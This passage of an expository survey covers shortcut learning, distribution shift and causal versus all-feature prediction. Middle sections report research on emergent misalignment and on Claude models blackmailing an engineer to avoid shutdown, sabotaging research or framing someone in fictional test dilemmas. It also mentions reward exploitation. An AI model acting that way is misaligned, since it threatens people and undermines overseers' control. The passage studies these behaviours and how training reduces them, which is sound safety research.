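| (0, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.8) | −0.6 |

All three solutions have zero training loss, so the fine-tuning data give no reason to prefer one. In a real network, pretraining also determines which features the layers already compute, so it changes how available each feature is as well as its initial weight.

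McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the MNLI training set, increasing its size by about 8%. BERT then scored 100% on every type of HANS pair, and ESIM, an older network without BERT's pretraining on a large body of text, scored at least 99%. But BERT had learned a broader rule from the same examples, and the two networks performed differently on sentence patterns left out of the added data. In one of these experiments, BERT scored 84% on overlap pairs with relative clauses ("The pilots called the nurse who the cooks saw" does not entail "The nurse called the cooks"), while ESIM scored 4%.

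The broader rule was sometimes wrong. When BERT was trained without any examples of the pattern, its accuracy on pairs such as "The nurse remembered that the pilot slept" and "The pilot slept" fell from 99% to 43%, although the first sentence entails the second. It still scored zero on the passive pairs. BERT and ESIM also differ in architecture, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining.

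Language models can pass through a shortcut stage during pretraining. *CxMP* (2026) tested models at successive points in training on questions such as who ends up with a receipt after one person provides another with it. The models first answered at random, then relied on simple cues such as the nearest noun, and later became more accurate. The largest models relied on these cues less than the mid-sized ones did.

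### Shortcuts in current language models

Unlike BERT, current models usually answer such questions from a written instruction, without fine-tuning on MNLI. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested whether eight of these models could still answer after all the nouns were removed from both sentences. A person often can't judge what is left. They measured the share of above-chance accuracy that each model kept. With three labels, chance is 33.3%, so a fall from 90% to 70%, for example, leaves 36.7 of 56.7 points, or 65%.

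The comparison set was ANLI, whose writers tried to fool strong models and so left fewer simple cues.

| Model | Share kept on MNLI (%) | Share kept on ANLI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 43 | 38 |

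Every model except Grok 4.7 kept far more of its performance on MNLI. Grok reasons before it answers, and its result comes from only 400 items per task. The two OLMo models learned from the same data and were about equally robust, despite their different sizes.

To test whether memorisation of MNLI could explain the results, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis compared items whose premise appears in OLMo's pretraining data with items whose premise does not, and found no consistent difference in robustness. They also wrote 368 new items that no model could have seen. All eight language models kept more of their accuracy on new items in MNLI's style than on new items without its cues. When they removed function words, which include negations, the advantage reversed.

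This is good evidence that the dataset contains the cues and that current models can use them. It is weaker evidence that models rely on the cues in ordinary use, because a model that uses a negation when the nouns are missing may well use the whole sentence when it is intact.

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues looked for a different shortcut, the link between a sentence's grammatical pattern and its subject area (*Learning the Wrong Lessons*, 2025). They fine-tuned three OLMo-2 models on facts about places, people, organisations and creative works, and gave each type of fact its own sequence of parts of speech, so a model could use the pattern to tell which kind of answer to give. The models completed 92% to 94% of the facts correctly with the pattern used in training. When the same facts were put in another subject area's pattern, accuracy fell to between 40% and 51%.

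The models had seen the facts in training, so the drop shows that recall depended on the pattern. Accuracy was still at least 90% when key words in the familiar pattern were replaced with their opposites. Replacing them with random words of the right part of speech cut accuracy to 24% or less, so the pattern alone was not enough. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, lost as much accuracy from the change of pattern as the smallest, with 1 billion.

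Shaib and colleagues created the perfect correlation themselves. In released models, the effect depended on the task. OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on a sentiment task fell from 85% to 48% when the instructions kept their meaning but followed the pattern of another task. On an inference task, Llama-4-Maverick's accuracy fell only from 84% to 81%.

### Narrow examples and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves, for example whether it refuses harmful requests. Fine-tuning on demonstrations still has the form of ERM. The input is the text so far, the label is the next word or part of a word, and the loss is cross-entropy. But developers want good behaviour in situations the demonstrations don't cover, and the training risk doesn't measure that.

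In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning a model on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave harmfully in unrelated conversations. The rules "give harmful answers on this topic" and "give harmful answers" fit the training examples equally well.

The strength with which the model represents the topic can affect which of these rules gradient descent learns. Let a positive score mean a harmful answer. The score is b + w·s for questions on the training topic and b for all others, where s is the strength of the topic feature. Before fine-tuning, b = −1 and w = 0. Fine-tuning raises the score on the topic to +1, and each step changes b and w in the ratio 1 to s, so the general weight b rises by 2/(1 + s²).

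If s = 0.5, b ends at +0.6 and the model also gives harmful answers on every other topic. If s = 2, b ends at −0.6 and the model gives harmful answers only on the trained topic. The results differ because a purely narrow solution needs a squared weight change of 4/s² and a purely general one needs 4, so the general solution needs a smaller change when the topic feature is weak. Adding harmless answers on other topics to the training data would hold b at −1 and force the narrow solution. This small model only illustrates the principle, and language models have far more than one general feature.

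Several studies have looked for the feature that corresponds to b. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) split GPT-4o's internal activity into many features and found one that steers the model towards misalignment. In the pretraining data, this feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Amplifying single features made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of answers, and steering in the opposite direction returned misaligned models almost to normal. Among a million web documents, those most closely linked to the features were about villains and domination.

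On this account, pretraining has already supplied a general "harmful character" feature, and raising its weight is an easy way to fit the narrow data. Consistent with this, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on the test questions before the narrow fine-tuning predicted how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

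Finding a narrow solution has proved difficult. None of the 29 learning-rate schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* gave better behaviour on other topics at a similar or lower training loss. These tests covered only one model and one topic, and changing the schedule adds no training examples that would penalise the general rule.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) kept one persona direction out of the model's activity. After fine-tuning on bad advice about extreme sports, broad misalignment was 25.9% in the ordinary model and 0.0% in the modified one. The experiment leaves open whether the modified model learned a narrow solution or failed to learn the narrow behaviour at all. It scored zero on the sports questions, against 0.8 for the ordinary model, but these scores rest on only 5 and 13 answers.

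Experiments that control pretraining can test its role better. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) trained models from scratch on artificial tasks that had an aligned and a misaligned way of answering, then fine-tuned them on misaligned answers in one small area. On a hard task, misaligned answers spread further to other areas when the pretraining data contained more of them. Their rate in other areas rose from about 20% to 37% of the rate in the fine-tuned area. On an easy task, the pretraining mixture made little difference.

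The order of the data may matter too. In one experiment in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), small transformers trained on misaligned data mostly late in pretraining responded as well to corrective fine-tuning as those trained on little of it throughout. Transformers trained on it mostly early looked less misaligned at the end of pretraining, but fine-tuning removed less of their misalignment. In another experiment the differences were negligible.

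Researchers still disagree about how much there is to explain about emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) treats it as ordinary generalisation, because a single fitted direction in the model's activity partly predicts how misaligned its answers become when the wording of a question changes. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it sensitive to superficial properties of the data. A few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model immediately, but most of this rapid recovery disappeared when the researchers equalised response lengths. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites earlier evidence that measured rates of misalignment shift substantially with the choice of judge or threshold, so it compares each harmful training set with a matched harmless one.

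### Training on the action and training on the reasons

Good behaviour can generalise too narrowly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In each test, the model has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of fine-tuning, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

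| Fine-tuning data | Size (million tokens) | Misbehaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Similar dilemmas, the model behaves well | 30 | 15 |
| Similar dilemmas, the model also reasons about its values | About 30 | About 3 |
| The same kind of data, larger set | 85 | About 1 |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 | About 1 |

The first two training sets show the same decision in much the same situations. The researchers obtained the responses with more reasoning by adding an instruction about ethics while generating them, then removing it before training. The advice data resemble the test much less, because the user faces the dilemma and the model takes no action itself, yet they worked as well as a set 28 times as large.

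The larger difference appeared on a separate automated audit of behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the test score without a matching improvement on the audit. The model trained on advice did best on the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on similar dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data.

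A test that resembles the training data therefore has the same weakness as MNLI accuracy. It can't distinguish a model that has learned to decline a familiar kind of temptation from one that has learned why to decline it. Written reasons may help because they turn one decision into a long label that fewer rules fit. Lopez-Paz had made a related point when he attributed IRM's difficulties partly to how little information a single label carries.

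The experiments do not prove that the reasons in the responses reduced misbehaviour. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to follow its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Without this step, misbehaviour was 19%, almost as high as with no training, so the advice format alone did little. But the rewriting may have improved the responses in several ways.

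Kutasov and colleagues also changed what the model had learned about AI characters in general. They suspected that Claude treats an unfamiliar dilemma as the opening of a dramatic story and relies on its pretraining data for how an AI would act. Consistent with this, misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Further training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. This training is ERM on the next word, but a low loss on a story does not directly measure how the model behaves.

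The comparison with ERM becomes looser in reinforcement learning, which usually follows fine-tuning on demonstrations. The model writes its own response y to a prompt x, and training adjusts the model to

maximise E[r(x, y)], with y drawn from the model itself,

where r is a reward. There is no correct label, and the distribution of the responses changes whenever the model does. The uniform-convergence guarantee for a fixed distribution therefore doesn't apply directly. Underspecification remains, because two models can earn the same reward in training and act differently elsewhere.

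In these experiments, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. The model's behaviour in the dilemmas also improved faster when the prompts included more varied instructions and descriptions of software tools it never needed. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from exploiting a faulty reward when its training environments encourage that. The unwanted behaviour earns more than the intended one there, so the conflict between them is built into the training, like the one between colour and shape on the coloured digits.

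## Tests on real changes of population, and whether causal features predict better

The case for causal features rests on the assumption that they predict better than other features after a distribution shift. This is true of Colored MNIST because its makers kept the relation between digit and label fixed and reversed the relation between colour and label. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt tested the assumption on tables of real data, mostly about people. On all 16 tasks, models that used every available feature predicted at least as well in a new population as models restricted to causal features.

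### Sorting the features

The tasks cover health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In each, a model trains on one part of a population and makes predictions for another. The table describes six of the tasks. The arguably causal features include the causal ones.

| Label to predict | Training population | New population | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
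| Income of at least $56,000 | Eight US regions | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | People with a high school diploma | People without one | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Diabetes | White people | Other racial groups | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Voting in a presidential election | Northeast, North Central and West | South | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Death in hospital | Patients with other or no insurance | Medicare patients | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |
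| Household income at least three times the poverty line | US citizens | Non-citizens | 54 | 43 | 15 |

Nastl and Hardt sorted the features using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. They called a feature *causal* only if it almost certainly affects the label and the label is unlikely to affect it. The *arguably causal* group adds features that may affect the label, including those that the label may also affect. A feature is *anti-causal* if the label almost certainly affects it and it is hard to argue that the feature affects the label.

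For diabetes, the causal features are sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity is only arguably causal. It raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal, since diabetes makes them more likely.

### How large the differences were

For each group of features, Nastl and Hardt trained between 12 and 23 kinds of model, from boosted decision trees to neural networks, and tried 50 settings for each. They selected models by accuracy on held-out data from the training population. Models with all features had the highest accuracy in both populations on all 16 tasks, allowing for statistical error. On seven tasks, models with only the causal features did little more than predict the more common label.

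Adding anti-causal features to the causal features also raised accuracy in the new population on all five tasks. Used alone, however, the anti-causal features predicted no better than a constant answer in the training population, and on two of the tasks they did extremely badly in the new population.

The size of the advantage varied greatly between tasks. For diabetes, every selected model scored about 83% in the new population, as did always giving the same answer, so the choice of features changed the score by at most about one percentage point. For income, the best model scored about 20 points higher than always giving the same answer.

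*When Shifts Happen*, a 2026 conference presentation by Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, gives accuracies for the same three groups of features. The slides omit the dataset names, so the figures indicate the typical size of the gap and are not an exact replication.

| Model | Training population: causal / arguably causal / all (%) | New population: causal / arguably causal / all (%) |
|---|---|---|
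| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 81.2 / 84.8 / 85.2 | 69.9 / 76.7 / 77.0 |
| Neural network | 80.5 / 81.9 / 83.6 | 69.7 / 73.8 / 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 80.9 / 83.8 / 78.4 | 69.6 / 73.5 / 72.3 |
| IRM | 67.9 / 68.2 / 71.2 | 61.2 / 63.0 / 64.9 |

In the new population, boosted trees score 7 points lower with only causal features than with all features, but only 0.3 points lower with the arguably causal ones. The neural network and group DRO do slightly better with the arguably causal features than with all features. The strict causal selection is therefore clearly worse than using all features, but the evidence against the broader selection is much weaker.

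Methods that search for causes or invariance did not change the picture. On the eight tasks with enough training environments, IRM and four related methods never beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction ran on six tasks. On four of them, no subset of the features passed its test of invariance, and on a fifth it returned nothing. For unemployment it returned two features, one of which was whether the person had worked in the previous week, an effect of unemployment and not a cause. (With samples this large, the test can reject a subset for even a small departure from invariance.)

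Nastl and Hardt also checked whether errors in their sorting could explain the result. They removed causal features one at a time and tried 500 random subsets of features on each of 14 tasks. Only one task produced subsets that clearly beat the full set. That task is to predict whether a pupil will answer a question correctly, and accuracy at new schools rose when the model was not given the skill the question tested. That skill is almost certainly a cause of the answer, so the exception does not support selecting only causal features.

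### The worst case and the average case

These results do not contradict the theory, which promises something narrower than higher accuracy. Suppose the features include all direct causes of the label, and every possible new distribution Q comes from interventions on the features that leave the label's own mechanism alone. If the interventions can be arbitrarily large, the causal predictor satisfies

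h_causal ∈ argmin [ max over Q of R_Q(h) ], over all h in H,

where R_Q(h) is the risk of h on Q. It has the lowest risk in the worst case. After a mild change, another predictor can have a much lower risk, because the causal predictor gives up every other source of information as protection against changes that may never happen.

The coloured digits show where the balance lies. A causal rule is right 75% of the time everywhere, and a rule based on the shortcut is right 85% of the time in training. Let s be the share of the new population in which the shortcut has reversed, so that its rule is right only 15% of the time there. The accuracy of the shortcut rule is then

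0.85·(1 − s) + 0.15·s = 0.85 − 0.70·s.

It equals 0.75 when s = 1/7, or about 14%.

| Share reversed | Shortcut rule (%) | Causal rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | 75 |
| 10% | 78 | 75 |
| 14.3% | 75 | 75 |
| 20% | 71 | 75 |
| 50% | 50 | 75 |
| 100% | 15 | 75 |

The better choice also depends on how the user weighs the possible populations. If s is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 20%, the shortcut rule averages 78% and beats the causal rule, but its worst result, 71%, is lower than the causal rule's. The shortcut rule is better for a user who cares about average accuracy over many such populations, and the causal rule is better for one who must guarantee 75% in each.

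Regression has a similar break-even point. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, simulate the target

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of other features, and s is 1 in training. With s = 1 in the test as well, a model with all features does better. With s = −1, the model with only x does better. If x and r are independent and each feature has mean 0 and variance 1, the squared errors in excess of the noise are (1 − s)²·‖b‖² for all features and s²·‖b‖² for x alone. They are equal at s = ½. Using r therefore pays as long as its relation to the target keeps more than half its original strength. (The formula computes y from r, so one could equally call r a set of causes whose effects change.)

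In simulations, Nastl and Hardt separately shifted the label, the features and their hidden common causes. The causal features predicted better only when a strong shift affected the anti-causal features alone.

### Why the causal predictors lost accuracy too

Mild shifts explain only part of the result. In the calculation above, the causal rule keeps its accuracy while the other rule loses some. In the real tests, however, the causal predictors lost significantly more accuracy than the models with all features on seven tasks. They lost clearly less on only one task, death in hospital, where they predicted the more common label every time. Reddy and colleagues report that boosted trees lose 11.3 points with causal features and 8.2 with all features.

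One reason is that a model that nearly always predicts the majority label loses accuracy wherever that label is less common. High incomes are more common in New England, so always predicting a low income is 7.7 points less accurate there.

Causes missing from the data can have the same effect, even if the way the label arises does not change. Suppose that 60% of people with a degree have a high income in high-wage areas and 40% do in low-wage areas, but the data do not record the area's wage level. If 30% of graduates in the training population live in high-wage areas, 46% of graduates overall have a high income. The best rule for graduates predicts a low income and is right 54% of the time. In a new population where 70% of graduates live in high-wage areas, the same rule is right only 46% of the time.

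A non-causal feature can fix this. If employer insurance indicated the wage level exactly, a rule that used it would be right for 60% of graduates in both populations. In the real income data, removing employer insurance lowered accuracy in the new region. Nastl and Hardt suggest that employer insurance carries information about a person's economic and social surroundings.

Reddy and colleagues generalise this explanation. They attribute the success of models that use all features to hidden causes that affect both the features and the label, and whose distribution differs between environments. Adding features that carry information about a hidden cause makes the label more predictable within each environment and reduces how much the relation between features and label changes between environments.

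In the extreme case, the features capture everything relevant and the populations differ only in how common each combination of features is. The Bayes-optimal predictor is then the same in every population. Nastl and Hardt suggest that this may be a reason to use all the features to approximate it as closely as possible.

Machlanski and colleagues dispute how the study chose its causal features. Several features on the causal lists, such as birthplace and race in the income task, had some of the largest changes in their relation to the label between populations, while for many features outside the lists that relation hardly changed. They conclude that either the features were sorted wrongly or hidden causes interfered, and that the study therefore shows that the theory's assumptions fail on these data. They also object that nobody checked the features for stability before calling them causal.

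The diagnosis is convincing, but the objection would change the question, because a selection based on stability would test whether stable features generalise, which is close to true by definition. The practical hope was that knowing the causes would identify the stable features in advance, and on these tasks expert knowledge did not do so. Some causal effects may vary from place to place. Nastl and Hardt cite evidence that smaller classes improved teaching results in Tennessee but much less in California.

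### A few labels from the new population

A user who can label some examples from the new population does not have to choose a set of features beforehand. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) study how much causal knowledge helps in that case in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* They consider linear regression with squared loss, with a large training sample from the old distribution and a small labelled sample of size n from the new one.

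Causal knowledge takes the form of a list of M candidate feature sets that may be invariant. In the paper's example, the task is to predict skin cancer from two groups of causes and two groups of symptoms. The first group of symptoms is known to differ between populations with different skin tones, and the second may or may not. The candidate sets are therefore the causes alone and the causes plus the second group of symptoms. If that group is stable, both sets are safe and the larger one predicts better.

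The old data supply a fitted model for each candidate, and the new data only have to show which one is best. Whether they can depends on the *margin* Δ, the difference in risk on the new distribution between the best candidate and another:

- If every margin is at least of the order of ln(M)/n, their procedure matches the best candidate. This also requires enough old data and a limited shift in the distribution of the inputs.
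- If the margin is smaller, no algorithm can reliably identify the better candidate, even with two candidates and unlimited old data.

With two candidates and 100 new labels, ln(M)/n is about 0.007. Ordinary cross-validation may need a margin of the order of 1/√n, which is 0.1, so the careful procedure can exploit much smaller differences. (These figures leave out constant factors.)

Learning a linear rule with d features from the new data alone, to within ε of the lowest risk, takes a number of labels proportional to d/ε. In favourable cases, using the causal candidates reduces this to a number proportional to d. With 50 features and ε = 0.01, d/ε is 5,000, which is 100 times d.

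Kostin and colleagues also prove that, in linear causal models, large shifts produce large margins. Causal knowledge is therefore most useful after large shifts, which agrees with the break-even calculation. But the result assumes that the list contains a good candidate, and it is doubtful that one exists for many of the population surveys.

### DomainBed

A similar dispute exists in image classification. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the inventors of IRM, tested whether methods designed for new environments beat ERM under the same conditions. They built a test suite called DomainBed from seven datasets. Two are versions of MNIST, one with coloured digits and one with rotated digits. The others include PACS, which mixes photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and Terra Incognita, the wildlife camera images of Beery and colleagues.

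They compared nine methods, including ERM. For each method, they held out each environment in turn, trained on the rest, and tried 20 random settings. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. The table shows four of the methods. CORAL matches the mean and covariance of the features across environments. All columns except the last use settings chosen on held-out data from the training environments.

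| Method | Colored MNIST (%) | PACS (%) | Terra Incognita (%) | Average of seven datasets (%) | Colored MNIST, settings chosen on test environment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0 | 85.7 | 47.2 | 67.0 | 58.5 |
| IRM | 51.8 | 84.4 | 47.9 | 66.0 | 70.2 |
| Group DRO | 52.0 | 84.1 | 47.0 | 65.5 | 61.2 |
| CORAL | 51.7 | 86.0 | 46.4 | 67.2 | 57.6 |

No method beat ERM's average by more than a point. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ERM networks also beat the best published results on four datasets, by 0.8 to 2 points. They credit larger networks, more varied training images and careful tuning, and note that competing methods might gain from the same improvements. They recommend that anyone who proposes a method also say how to choose its settings without data from the test environment. This matters because IRM's lead of almost 12 points on the coloured digits, shown in the last column, depends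 on having such data.

ERM can match other methods and still be unreliable. It was wrong on more than half of the wildlife images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves ask whether ERM already performs as well as any method could, or whether the existing alternatives are just as poor.

The average for Colored MNIST also hides a complete failure in one test environment. When the test environment is one of the two where colour usually agrees with the label, the colour correlations in the two training environments roughly cancel, so ERM should learn the shapes and score up to 75%. When colour reverses in the test environment, a rule that follows colour scores 10%. The mean of 75, 75 and 10 is 53.3, close to the 52.0 that ERM achieved, so ERM could have reached its average while relying entirely on colour in the one test designed to detect that reliance.

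### Whether the shortcuts reverse

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks contain no shift that could expose a shortcut. They point to a pattern called *accuracy on the line*, in which models that are more accurate in the training environments also tend to be more accurate in the new one. If a shortcut were harmful in the new environment, the models that are more accurate in training should tend to be less accurate there.

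The coloured digits show why. Suppose a rule follows colour on a share u of the images where colour and shape disagree, and follows shape on the rest. Its training accuracy is 75 + 10u per cent. If colour is right for 10% of new images, its accuracy on them is 75 − 65u per cent, so rules that do better in training do worse on the new images. If colour is still right for 80% of new images, the new accuracy is 75 + 5u per cent, and the two accuracies rise together. The direction changes when colour is right for 75% of new images, where following colour and following shape are equally accurate.

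An earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, derives a similar condition. A benchmark is a reliable test of causal features if the correlations between non-causal features and the label reverse in the new environment, or become weak enough relative to the noise. By this standard, ERM's success on the other benchmarks is little evidence of how it would perform after a reversal. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen warns against assuming that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use. Pretraining further complicates the comparison because recent gains on such benchmarks may come from stronger pretrained networks rather than better methods, a possibility that *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* examines.

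This criticism does not show how often harmful reversals happen. Nastl and Hardt took their populations from existing surveys and records rather than constructing the shifts. If shortcuts seldom reverse in such data, using all features there is good advice, and Nastl and Hardt reasonably place the burden of proof on those who recommend causal methods.

But average accuracy can miss reversals that affect only part of a population. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks for groups of test examples on which accuracy on the line breaks down. They found such groups, and the examples in each group shared recognisable features. Such a search could also find some groups by chance, so it matters that the groups make sense and that the pattern holds for models not used in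 the search.

Nastl and Hardt name two medical cases where causal knowledge might help. In one, researchers trained models on intensive-care records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. When the hospital changed its information system in 2008, models that used the raw measurements became much less accurate. Models that used clinical concepts, which group different measurements of the same bodily quantity, lost little accuracy.

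In the other case, a model predicted deaths from pneumonia so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. In the hospital records, patients with asthma died less often than others because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A model that learned this correlation would classify them as low-risk, and doctors who relied on it would treat them at home, without the intensive care that had kept their death rate low.
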